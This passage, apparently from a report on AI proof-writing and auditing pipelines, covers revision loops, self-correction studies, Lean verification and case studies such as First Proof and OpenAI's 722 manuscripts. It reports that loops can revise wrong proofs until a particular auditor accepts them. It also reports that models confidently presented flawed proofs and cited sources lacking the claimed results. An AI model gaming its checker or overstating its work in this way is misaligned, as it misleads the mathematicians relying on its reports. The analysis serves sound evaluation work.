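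| Weaken the conclusion | Change the same lemma to "if 12 divides n², then 6 divides n" | Yes |

Other results can keep citing the lemma once its new proof passes an audit, unless its statement has changed. In that case, every result that uses the lemma needs to be rechecked.

#### Repairing the lemma about 12

The false lemma was that if 12 divides n², then 12 divides n. The simplest correction is to conclude only that 6 divides n. Suppose three later results used the original lemma.

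| Later result | After the repair |
|---|---|
| 144 divides n² | False for n = 6. All that follows is that 36 divides n² |
| n²/12 is a multiple of 12 | False for n = 6, where n²/12 = 3 |
| n²/12 is a multiple of 3 | Still true, since 36 divides n² |

An auditor that corrected only the lemma would leave two false results in the proof. Both follow correctly from the old lemma, so neither contains a new mistake. If the final theorem depends only on the third result, the pipeline can delete the two false ones and keep the theorem. If the theorem depends on 144 dividing n², weakening the lemma breaks the proof.

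The auditor could instead add the assumption that 8 divides n². A square has an even number of factors of 2, so if n² has at least three, it has at least four. Then n has at least two, so 4 divides n. Since 3 also divides n, 12 divides n. This keeps the conclusion and all three later results, but anyone who uses the lemma must now show that 8 divides n², so a searcher who knows only that 12 divides n² can't use it.

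After the auditor repairs a lemma, a dependency graph shows which results to recheck. The auditor starts with those that use the lemma directly. If one of them can still be proved as stated using the repaired lemma, it forces no changes in the results that depend on it. If its statement has to change, the auditor rechecks the results that use it, and so on up to the theorem.

### The revision loop

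Many systems repeat the audit and the correction until a proof passes. Huang and Yang's pipeline works as follows, with the same model in every role:

1. The model writes a solution.
2. It reviews and improves its own work, which gives it a second budget for reasoning. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first attempt nearly always used up its budget.
3. The verifier checks each step and lists critical errors and gaps. After a critical error, it skips the steps that depend on the error but still checks independent parts. After a gap, it assumes the missing claim and continues.
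4. An optional review removes objections that are mistaken.
5. The model revises the solution and returns it to the verifier. If it disagrees with an objection, it rewrites the passage more clearly.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes five checks in a row and gives up on one that keeps failing.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. When each model instead chose the best of 32 solutions, it scored between 21% and 38%. Huang and Yang judged from experience that their verifier seldom missed a critical error, but they did not measure how often it did.

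*Escaping the Cognitive Well* later reported a much worse result for the same pipeline, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pipeline produced solutions to 28 of 30 hard olympiad-style problems that passed all five checks with full marks. Most of these solutions were completely wrong, and expert graders gave the pipeline only 24% overall. This was partly due to the loophole described earlier, in which the grader accepted a solution that admitted it was incomplete.

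#### Why loops favor persuasive proofs

Suppose an auditor accepts 15% of flawed proofs, and a searcher that can't solve the problem submits ten different flawed attempts. If the loop stops at the first acceptance, the chance that it accepts a flawed proof is

1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%.

Requiring five acceptances in a row would cut this chance to less than 0.1% if the auditor's mistakes were independent. But if 15% of the attempts contain flaws that the auditor never detects, those attempts will pass all five checks, and the chance remains 80%.

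Each round of revision removes flaws that the auditor can detect, so the flaws that remain tend to be ones it can't. A weaker model that hasn't found a valid proof may therefore revise a wrong one until this particular auditor accepts it.

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* reports reruns of problems its full pipeline had solved, this time without the step that extracts and tests conjectures. In six of the reruns it describes, the final proof fell short of full marks, and all six scored zero. Scores also rose and fell between rounds, so some revisions replaced a better proof with a worse one.

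Stricter auditing helps in a loop because a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong answer, while a false rejection usually leads to another round. The team compared its strict grader, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a version that was also given three earlier attempts at the problem.

| | Strict grader | With earlier attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions accepted | 17.2% | 26.9% |
| Good solutions rejected | 26.1% | 8.8% |
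| Agreement with human grades | 28.1% | 49.8% |

The strict grader agreed with people much less often, but the pipeline did better with it. Agreement meant choosing the same one of four grade bands as people did, so a grader could differ on partial credit and still stop wrong proofs. The team also limited the grader's feedback to a short list of mistakes, some worded as questions.

#### Repairing a proof of something false

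If the claim is false, no revision of the proof can succeed. Dekoninck and colleagues tested this case with false statements from the March 2026 edition of BrokenArXiv, letting models critique and revise their attempts up to twice.

| Model | Accuracy without revision | Accuracy with revision | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 34.8% | 2.64 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 7.1% | 27.8% | 2.86 |
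| GLM 5.1 | 12.1% | 12.5% | 3.00 |

Revision helped two of the models, but the most common failure was to keep repairing the proof instead of rejecting the statement. GLM 5.1 used nearly all its attempts, which suggests that its critiques kept flagging errors in the proof but not the possibility that the statement was false.

Telling a model that it may disprove the statement does not remove this bias. In a separate test that allowed disproof, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged 81.3% of true statements but only 60.7% of false ones. Newer models are far better at resisting false claims, as the August results for GPT-6.1 Sol showed. But a loop still needs a way to abandon a lemma, such as asking a fresh solver to prove the negation after several failed repairs.

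### Can models correct themselves?

In 2023 the evidence suggested that models usually couldn't correct their own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to check their answers to school mathematics problems without outside feedback. After two rounds of review, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% and Llama-2's from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5 changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

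Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but they had used the answer key to stop the revisions once the model's answer was correct. When the 2023 team did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. The key kept the model from changing correct answers to wrong ones, which it could not avoid on its own.

Debate between copies of a model did not make up for the lack of outside feedback. Three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% after two rounds of debate, with nine responses in total, while the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

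More recent results are mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* finds that self-correction methods can improve accuracy, though some of the methods it includes use outside feedback or extra training. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models without outside feedback. On school mathematics, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 10 of 28 cases. But it raised the score of the small model Llama-3.1-8B from 17.4% to 43.0%, even though 19.1% of its correct answers became wrong.

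Both results are possible because the effect depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If A is the share of answers that are correct before revision, R the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and H the share of correct answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A)R − AH.

Suppose revision corrects 35% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of correct ones.

| Correct before revision | Change in accuracy |
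|---|---|
| 20% | +27 points |
| 87.5% | 0 |
| 95% | −3 points |

Revising everything can therefore help a weak searcher whose results are mostly wrong, but it would damage a collection of mostly correct lemmas. In Zhang's tests, Phi-4-reasoning-plus began with 1,220 correct answers out of 1,319, and revision corrected 27 wrong answers and spoiled 31 correct ones. Many of its attempts ran out of reasoning budget, so the model might do better with a larger one. It is safer for an auditor to revise a lemma only when a specific objection to it has survived a second check.

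These studies mostly compare final answers, but a revision can also spoil a proof without changing its conclusion. Shao and colleagues found that DeepSeekMath-V2 could improve a proof using an external verifier's report, even though it tended to overrate its own work.

#### Feedback from a mechanical checker

A mechanical checker gives more dependable feedback. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models wrote proofs about whether programs were equivalent, and software checked every step. The share of correct proofs rose from 56.4% on the first attempt to 79.7% after the models revised them using the checker's messages. Claude Opus gained the most, from 54.5% to 97.5%, while GPT-6 Luna rose from 40.5% to 73.5%.

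Some of this gain may come from the extra attempts, since the comparison is with a single response. But the kind of error also mattered. The models eventually repaired 125 (79%) of the 159 proofs that had the right form and conclusion but contained an invalid step. When a message identifies one bad step, a model evidently has a good chance of correcting it.

The models in that study repaired their own proofs. The nearest evidence on a stronger model repairing a weaker one's work is the VeriContest experiment described earlier, in which Claude Opus took over the theorems that Luna had failed to prove. Lean checked Opus's proofs, so the experiment provides little evidence about corrections in ordinary prose.

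### MathEye: keeping the parts that work

A revision loop may rewrite an entire proof to correct one step, and risk breaking the rest. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Sorry to QED*, describe MathEye, a system that keeps the working parts of a failed Lean proof:

1. ChatGPT 5.1 writes a Lean proof divided into intermediate lemmas.
2. MathEye runs the proof and replaces each failing part with the placeholder `sorry`. It starts with a small block around the error and replaces a larger one only if the error persists.
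3. It draws a dependency graph of the result, including standard mathematical links that the draft left out.
4. It chooses a set of missing statements that would complete the proof with the least human effort.
5. It puts each statement to a mathematician in ordinary notation, as a yes-or-no question.

One example is a proof about a function f with f(−x) = −f(x) and a continuous derivative. The draft needed the lemma that f(x) is the integral of f′ from 0 to x, but Lean rejected the steps in the lemma's proof stating that f(0) = 0 and that the integral equals f(x) − f(0). MathEye used one question about the lemma instead of a separate question about each step, because one answer would settle both.

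MathEye counts both the number of questions and the difficulty of each one. If it counted only the number, it could fill every gap with a single question about the whole theorem. A language model estimates how hard each statement is, and the system adds a penalty if the statement's Lean context is long or cluttered.

Chen and colleagues tested MathEye on 30 graduate-level theorems in analysis and algebra, with mathematics students answering the questions.

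| System | Theorems completed |
|---|---|
| Five automated systems combined, one attempt each | 6 |
| The same systems, revising with Lean's feedback | 9 |
| MathEye with human answers | 28 |

The median theorem took five questions and about three minutes of a student's time. Choosing the statements carefully, instead of asking about every gap, reduced the total number of questions from 416 to 187, and from 54 to 12 on one theorem.

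The table's results for students and automated systems aren't directly comparable, because a student's "yes" enters the Lean proof as an assumption. The students said whether they could establish a statement but did not have to write out a proof. Lean then confirmed that the theorem followed from their answers, so these are conditional results in the sense used earlier. If a student wrongly approved a false statement, Lean would still accept the proof that relied on it. The automated systems had to prove much more themselves, though the team gave them some credit for proofs that assumed basic steps.

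A stronger auditor could take the student's place, but a "yes" from a language model is even less reason to stop checking, so the auditor should return a Lean proof of each missing statement. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) describes a system that does this without a person. When a proof fails, the system writes an outline with placeholders, tries to prove each one, and divides those that fail into smaller parts. By default, its prover makes two attempts per pass and up to 32 passes.

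### What simplification reveals and loses

An auditor may also rewrite a correct proof to make it shorter or clearer. This can reveal an assumption that the proof never uses. For example, a searcher might prove that if p is a prime greater than 2 and p divides n², then p divides n. The proof works for every prime, so the auditor can delete "greater than 2" and get a more general lemma. The auditor can also merge two lemmas that have the same proof.

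Sometimes a shorter argument removes a source of error. The earlier proof that the distances from x to 1 and to 3 add up to at least 2 left out the numbers from 1 to 3. A proof by cases has to cover x < 1, 1 ≤ x ≤ 3 and x > 3. A single line does the same work:

|x − 1| + |3 − x| ≥ |(x − 1) + (3 − x)| = 2.

The simpler proof uses the rule that |a| + |b| is never less than |a + b|, which holds for all numbers, so it doesn't need separate cases. An auditor that instead shortened the original by writing "the other cases are similar" would only hide the omission. The case x > 3 mirrors x < 1, but the numbers from 1 to 3 need a different calculation.

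Side conditions are also easy to lose. Simplifying (x² − 1)/(x − 1) to x + 1 is correct only if x ≠ 1, and canceling a from ab = ac is correct only if a ≠ 0. A rewrite that drops the condition looks cleaner, and the error may not appear until a later step uses the excluded value.

Shortening a proof can also remove steps that a reader needs. Dekoninck and colleagues had people mark models' solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The markers found that solutions from the open model Qwen3.5-397B were often too short and left out important details, while solutions from GLM 5 were often too long, with dense paragraphs. An auditor that shortens a proof should therefore keep the full version, in case a later checker needs a step that looked routine.

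A system may simplify a proof before auditing it. The block method in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* allows three attempts at a faithful rewrite, then audits the last one even if it still differs from the original proof. Auditing the original would be safer in that case.

#### Shortening proofs in Lean

Lean makes simplification much safer because an auditor can recompile the proof after every change. *LeanPolish* (2026) describes one easy check, a Mathlib tool that flags steps that can be removed without changing what remains to be proved.

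*ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to shorten Lean proofs, using Lean to reject versions that failed. The model shortened proofs of competition problems by 87% on one collection and 57% on another, and a set of 2025 olympiad proofs by 49%. The shorter proofs compiled faster and were better training material for other models. The team also tried repairing shortened proofs that failed to compile, but the repaired versions were longer than the originals.

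In *Par for the Proof* (2026), a frontier model without special training proposes a change to a proof, Lean checks it, and the system keeps the new version only if its score improves. The system shortened proofs by 80.5% on average, at a cost of $2.83 per problem. The score depended mainly on how many versions the system could check, rather than on how much guidance the model received. Repeated attempts are much less risky here than in a loop that ends when a language model approves, because a persuasive explanation has no effect on Lean.

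### The shortened Riemann proof

The largest case of simplification so far is the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On November 25, 2026, five days after the announcement of the original, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a shorter version that they had written with Claude. Rubinstein gives these sizes:

| Version | Lines |
|---|---|
| Original | About 17 million |
| Readable edition | About 300,000 |
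| Compact edition | About 76,000 |

The compact edition has less than 0.5% as many lines as the original. The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, so its makers did not treat the shortest proof as the easiest to read.

The five final theorems have exactly the same statements in both versions, so Rubinstein could check the compact edition as a new proof, without comparing its 76,000 lines with the longer version's 17 million to see whether anything essential was missing. All 794 of its files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator confirmed that the code proved those five theorems, in a five-hour run that included the six kernel checks mentioned earlier.

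Rubinstein had to run Comparator without its sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs reached the same verdict.

The check does not depend on whether the original proof was correct or how Claude and Sernau's team shortened it, so it doesn't show that the short version preserves every useful idea or intermediate lemma from the original. A mathematician who wanted to reuse a lemma would have to check whether the short version still contains it. If the original had been written in prose, an equally drastic shortening would have needed a full new audit, with no kernel to settle disagreements.

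### Rules for accepting a correction

**Comparing the statements before and after a revision can show whether the auditor weakened them.** A new lemma can safely replace an old one if it implies the old one. For example, "If a prime p divides n², then p divides n" can replace the same lemma restricted to primes above 2. Replacing "12 divides n" with "6 divides n" would weaken the claim. In Lean, the best protection is to prevent the model from changing the statement. The system in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) takes only the body of each revised proof and attaches it to the original theorem, so a repair cannot weaken the theorem. For proofs written in prose, the auditor can list every changed assumption, definition and conclusion, and a second checker can compare that list with the two versions.

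**The correction and what depends on it need rechecking.** *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026), a study of agents that repair computer code, argues that evidence should stay attached to the version it describes. So if the old lemma passed an audit, that isn't evidence for the new one. Lin and colleagues send the revised proof back to their global verifier, which must read all of it even if it finds a fatal gap early. One report can then cover several errors, and the next revision is less likely to fix one while leaving the others.

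**The model that checks a correction should not be the one that wrote it.** *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems, reports that a model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, even when it checked them in a separate call. The paper gives no error rates for this, but a survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), similarly concludes from earlier research that self-correction suffers when the critic shares the author's blind spots. If a model makes an error because it doesn't know a fact, asking it again can't supply that fact.

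A fresh checker should receive the original problem and the corrected proof, but not the conversation that produced the correction. If the strongest model wrote the correction, the checker could be a model from another family, or Lean if the lemma is short enough to formalize easily. When neither is available, the pipeline can keep the correction as a conjecture and mark the results that depend on it as conditional.

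## How complete pipelines have done on research problems

In a few projects, mathematicians have judged the output of a complete pipeline after models had written and checked each proof, whereas a benchmark measures how often an auditor errs on proofs that experts have already marked. None of these projects paired a weak searcher with a clearly stronger auditor. Most public systems use the same model, or models of similar strength, to write and check proofs. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025), for example, all the agents are copies of GPT-5 with different instructions.

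The table covers Aletheia, a research system from Google DeepMind, and three entries in First Proof, the collection of problems from mathematicians' unpublished work.

| Project | Searcher | Auditor or adviser | What experts upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia on Erdős problems | Gemini Deep Think | The same model | 13 of 200 solutions |
| OpenAI in First Proof, round 1 | An unreleased model | ChatGPT, with help from people | Probably 5 of 10 |
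| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in First Proof, round 2 | Several models in one product | The same product | 4 or 5 of 10 |
| ProofCouncil in First Proof, round 2 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | A council of models, including Claude and Gemini | 6 or 7 of 10 |

### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia as a loop of three agents, in which a generator writes a solution, a verifier checks it, and a reviser corrects it. The whole system runs on an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, so the verifier is no stronger than the generator. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), Aletheia can search the web to confirm that a theorem exists and use outside programs to check complicated expressions, so it doesn't have to rely on the model's memory.

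DeepMind's largest test used 700 conjectures marked "open" in an online database of Erdős problems. After the system screened its own solutions, human reviewers graded 200 of those that remained and found 13 correct in a meaningful sense, the 6.5% mentioned earlier.

A pipeline can have a low yield even when its auditor has a respectable score. Correct proofs are very rare on problems this hard, so most of the proofs the auditor passes will be flawed.

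*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that five of the 13 successes seemed to be new solutions that the system found by itself, while the other eight problems already had solutions in print. Ju and colleagues, however, credit Aletheia with four problems.

"Open" in this database means only that nobody has recorded a solution. In October 2025 it listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports published solutions to ten problems that the database had not marked as solved. An auditor's check that a proof is valid doesn't show whether it is new, so a pipeline that claims discoveries also needs to search the literature.

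#### Correct for a reading that nobody meant

Some of the 187 solutions that reviewers did not uphold were valid proofs of the problem as literally worded, which allowed an easy reading that its author did not intend.

For example, someone might ask whether there are infinitely many triples of positive whole numbers a, b and c such that a + b = c and c is larger than the square of the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Taken literally, this is easy. If a and b are both 2ᵏ, then c is 2ᵏ⁺¹. The only prime that divides them is 2, and c is larger than 2² whenever k is at least 2. But a number theorist would assume that a and b have no common factor. With that condition, the question becomes a case of the abc conjecture, one of the most famous problems in number theory.

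Every step of the easy proof is correct, so an auditor that checks it only against the problem's wording will pass it. Lean would also accept it if the formal statement left out the same condition. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* includes a preliminary check of whether a proof addresses the assigned problem, but this proof does address the problem as written. To flag the proof, an auditor would have to look up the question's source or treat a two-line answer to a problem that experts had left open as suspicious.

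A search over hundreds of hard problems is especially likely to turn up solutions to misworded ones, because those are often the easiest to solve. The 6.5% figure therefore understates how many of Aletheia's proofs were logically valid, but it better reflects how many were useful.

### The First Proof rounds

#### The first round

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research with the answers encrypted, then released the answers a week later. They had solved all ten but had not published any of the proofs. They did not grade the AI solutions, and *First Proof* (2026) warns that ten questions are too few for a benchmark.

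The Sociable reports that public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, confidently presented proofs for all ten problems, but only two of the proofs held up under expert review.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the same problems. In *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026), the company says at least five of the ten proofs have a high chance of being correct. It also thought at first that its proof for problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

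ChatGPT helped verify these proofs, so this was presumably a case of a weaker model checking the work of a stronger, unreleased one. People also chose the best of several attempts on some problems and asked the model to clarify parts of proofs after hearing from experts, so the result doesn't show how much ChatGPT's checks contributed. Ju and colleagues report that Aletheia solved six of the ten problems.

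#### The second round

The organizers controlled the next round much more tightly. They ran four systems themselves on ten new problems, with a 24-hour limit and no human help (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They had already tried the problems on several leading models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, and none had solved any within 30 minutes.

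The four systems produced 39 solutions, and a technical fault prevented the fortieth. Two or three expert referees marked each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing solution. For two others, the best solution needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, in metric geometry, yet all four submitted a solution. The rules called for ten solutions, so submitting one was not a claim to have solved the problem. But experts had to read the failed solutions as well as the successful ones, whatever the systems' internal checks had found.

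The best result came from ProofCouncil, which researchers at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University built around ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. When that model is stuck, it can consult a council of other models. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports a score of six or seven for ProofCouncil and four or five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone. The scores are ranges because some solutions were on the border between minor and major revisions.

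The council may have helped because models from different companies detect different errors. But it also used more computation, and a gap of about two problems out of ten could easily be due to chance. Some attempts cost almost $1,000 and still gave a wrong answer.

The referees repeatedly found that solutions explained routine parts in great detail and hurried over the hardest steps. Some solutions relied on "standard arguments" for a key claim without giving them. Others cited papers that did not contain the needed results, even though some of the systems tried to check citations. A proof like this can mislead an auditor that checks it step by step, because most of the steps are well supported.

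On one problem, three systems succeeded by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published. Several solutions reused the author's terms and labels without citing the paper. An auditor that checks only for mathematical errors would not flag this uncredited reuse.

Quality also varied a great deal between systems. *Pseudo-Formalization* used these solutions to build a test for auditors, but left out all the solutions from one of the four systems because each of its proofs contained so many errors.

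### Combining a written proof with Lean

Ju and colleagues built an open-source solver that adds a formal check to the usual loop of writing and checking proofs. Its first part, Rethlas, runs that loop in ordinary language, and its second, Archon, translates the proofs into Lean.

Rethlas has a generator and a verifier, both running on GPT-5.4. The generator can build small examples, look for counterexamples, and divide the problem into smaller goals. If several plans fail, it looks for what the failures have in common before it plans again. It can also search about 13.6 million statements from arXiv papers for theorems that might help.

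The verifier reads the proof in order, looking for errors and skipped steps. If the proof never uses one of its assumptions, the verifier checks whether the assumption is unnecessary or the proof has left out part of the argument. It looks up each cited theorem to confirm that the theorem exists, that it applies to the case, and that its terms mean the same thing as in the proof. If it finds a problem, it sends its objections to the generator, which revises the proof.

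Once a proof passes, Archon writes it in Lean and fills in whatever is missing.

The system solved a problem in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson had posed in 2014, with essentially no human help. The search engine found a crucial result by Jensen. Both Lean and Comparator accepted the final proof.

Archon had to fill nontrivial gaps in the written proof and in the works it cited, so the GPT-5.4 verifier had passed a proof that was incomplete by Lean's standards. This may not be a false acceptance, since mathematicians also accept proofs that leave out steps Lean would require. But it is a reason not to assume that a proof the verifier approves includes every step.

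In another case, Rethlas proved a result about algebraic groups for which the newer GPT-5.5 Pro gave a completely incorrect proof. A good procedure can evidently make up for an older model, at least on some problems. In a third case, Rethlas proved several conjectures that mathematicians had proposed and showed that one of their assumptions was unnecessary. It also found a counterexample when a different condition is removed. These are individual case studies, so they don't give a success rate.

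### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 was much larger than any of these projects. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and the 722 manuscripts in the release reported progress on 372 of them. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The model worked for an average of about three hours per result.

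OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). About 42% came with complete Lean proofs, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Buzzard later found that some of the formal statements did not state the paper's main result.

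OpenAI has used one model for several of these jobs before. According to its account of an earlier set of results, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a version of Astra found the arguments, helped people write them up, and then translated them into Lean. The independent check in such a process comes from Lean, not from a second model.

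According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results in the October papers. For the rest, reviewers couldn't see which approaches had failed or which steps were difficult for the model.

#### The sign error

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch. Some changes to the 14 revised manuscripts repaired proofs or corrected statements, while others clarified assumptions or updated a citation, the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company welcomed scrutiny, would correct errors promptly, and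 would withdraw any paper it could not fix.

More manuscripts could fail in the same way, because many depend on one another. Leech and colleagues point to a paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. The paper's proof relied on two other new results from the same release, and no one had confirmed either of them at the time.

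#### Why three withdrawals are not an error rate

The three failures are about 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but that is weak evidence of how many are wrong, because nobody had carefully checked all 722 within a day. If readers had checked 300, the failure rate among those would be 1%, and if only 30, 10%.

The count also depends on what qualifies as an error. Including the 14 revised manuscripts raises it to 17, or 2.4%, though some of the revisions were minor. Counting separate mistakes would lower the count, since a single wrong sign caused all three withdrawals.

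OSVerify later found mistakes in all 11 preprints it reviewed, but there is no evidence that those 11 were typical of the 722. The 11 preprints' main conclusions survived, so most readers would not group them with the three withdrawn papers.

To estimate the error rate reliably, experts would have to read a random sample of the manuscripts to the end. Even then, the estimate would cover only the papers OpenAI chose to publish. Someone using the model to search for solutions needs to know how often it is wrong across all 4,000 problems, which this estimate would not show.

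### Who does the checking

First Proof gives a rough idea of how long expert checking takes. Thirty referees met for two days to mark 39 solutions, so each solution took up to about a day and a half of one referee's time. At that rate, checking OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take one mathematician about 1,100 working days, or roughly five years. The total could be much higher, since First Proof limited solutions to 12 pages and one of OpenAI's papers has 199. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Scientific American that grading an AI solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

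Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, explains why mathematicians object to this work. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for work that a quick solution leaves for someone to do later. Cohn argues that AI proofs are often cryptic and badly motivated, with elaborate calculations and needless complications. They may be correct, and may even contain important new ideas, but reading them can be slow and unpleasant. Human proofs often start out the same way, but their authors usually try to clean them up before others read them.

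Mathematicians also get less credit for explaining or polishing a result than for finding it. One who spends a month making an AI proof readable may therefore get little recognition, though Cohn expects these norms to change.

Cohn argues more broadly that mathematics is about understanding as well as answers. Lists of open problems are meant to suggest useful lines of research, and whoever solves one should help others understand the solution. Cohn compares an unreadable proof to Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which, even if valid, has had little of the hoped-for impact because the wider community has not been able to understand it.

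#### Whether checked results are still cheaper

The usual reply is that getting a checked result can take people less work than when they had to find the proof themselves, though how much less depends on how many bad proofs they have to read for each good one. Cohn partly allows for this reply, hoping that going through an AI proof is at least easier than solving the problem from scratch.

Suppose checking a proof takes c hours and a share p of the proofs is worth keeping. Finding one good result then takes, on average,

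c / p hours.

In the Erdős search, p was 13/200, so each useful result took about 15 checks, or about 31 hours at two hours per check. That saves time if a mathematician would have needed 100 hours to solve the problem, but not if 20 would have been enough. If only the five apparently new solutions count, each took 80 hours of checking. For the best system in the second First Proof round, where p was at least 0.6, each useful result took fewer than two checks.

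A better auditor reduces the time people spend checking proofs by removing flawed ones first. Rejecting a flawed proof can also take much less time than confirming a valid one, so the average check may be shorter than these examples suggest.

In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimates from personal experience that AI makes "doing math" about 50% more productive, although it can often do in minutes what used to take hours. The overall gain is smaller because time also goes to understanding the result and to tasks that AI does less well, such as choosing what to prove and making the argument clear. Dynomight thinks the work could still go much faster, even with a person involved.

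In *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), András Juhász of Oxford questions whether mathematicians should resist the change. He argues that the goal is to increase public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries. In his view, people should preserve their ability to explore mathematics, but not leave problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

The people who check proofs can still be overwhelmed when each proof takes less time to produce and check. If checking becomes three times faster while the number of proofs grows tenfold, the total work of checking more than triples. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and reusing it, and that this process depends on limited human attention. Posting hundreds of manuscripts does not put them through that process,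 and may make it harder for readers to find the good ones.

#### What a machine check leaves for people

Lean can do much of the work of showing that a theorem is true, but not everyone finds that enough. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts claims that Lean has verified, but calls this an appeal to authority. By a stricter standard, Friedman does not know that OpenAI's results are true without studying them and becoming personally convinced.

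Karagila (2026), in *Blog posts from 2026*, refuses to read the Lean proof for an OpenAI preprint on the Partition Principle, a statement in set theory. Some readers thought this refusal justified dismissing Karagila's other criticisms of the preprint.

A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* points out that people gain skill and insight by working out a proof, and that some of this reaches readers through choices such as the order of the argument or a change in notation. A machine-written proof can pass every correctness check without providing these benefits.

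Many mathematicians use AI auditors to reduce their own reading rather than replace it. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models, asking them to find what is wrong with it, and then reading the argument critically. The models' objections often save time, but their agreement doesn't settle whether the argument is correct, because their errors are not independent.

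## How to test whether the auditor is reliable

Anyone who builds on an auditor's verdicts needs to know how many of the accepted results are wrong. That number depends on what the pipeline's searcher submits, so the people running the pipeline have to measure it themselves rather than rely on published error rates.

### Start with the base rate

Suppose a searcher submits 1,000 lemmas, of which 100 are valid. An auditor that rejects 5% of valid lemmas and accepts 15% of flawed ones will accept 95 valid lemmas and 135 flawed ones. So about 59% of the 230 accepted lemmas are flawed.

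In general, let p be the base rate, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. Flawed results that pass the audit make up (1 − p)a of all submissions, and valid results that pass make up p(1 − r). The share of accepted results that are wrong is therefore

(1 − p)a / ((1 − p)a + p(1 − r)).

Nie and colleagues use the same quantities to calculate expert effort. If experts read everything the auditor accepts, the number of results they read for each valid one is

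1 + (1 − p)a / (p(1 − r)).

With a = 0.15 and r = 0.05, the same auditor gives very different results for different searchers.

| Base rate | Accepted results that are wrong | Expert reviews per valid result | Reviews without an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 16.6 | 100 |
| 10% | 59% | 2.4 | 10 |
| 40% | 19% | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 6% | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The auditor saves the most work when the base rate is low, but its acceptances are also least trustworthy then. At a base rate of 10%, cutting false acceptances from 15% to 5% would lower the share of accepted results that are wrong from 59% to 32%. Eliminating false rejections would lower it only to 57%. The false acceptance rate therefore needs the most careful measurement when the searcher is weak.

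The base rate itself is unknown at first, but the auditor's own acceptance rate gives an estimate. If the auditor accepts a share s of all submissions, then

p = (s − a) / (1 − a − r).

If an auditor with the error rates above accepts 23% of submissions, the base rate of correct submissions is 10%. This estimate depends heavily on the false acceptance rate. If that rate were actually 20% instead of 15%, the base rate would be only 4%, and about 83% of the accepted results would be wrong. It is safer to estimate the base rate by having experts mark a random sample of submissions before the audit. Routine lemmas and difficult ones need separate samples, since an average over both would hide how unreliable the accepted difficult ones are.

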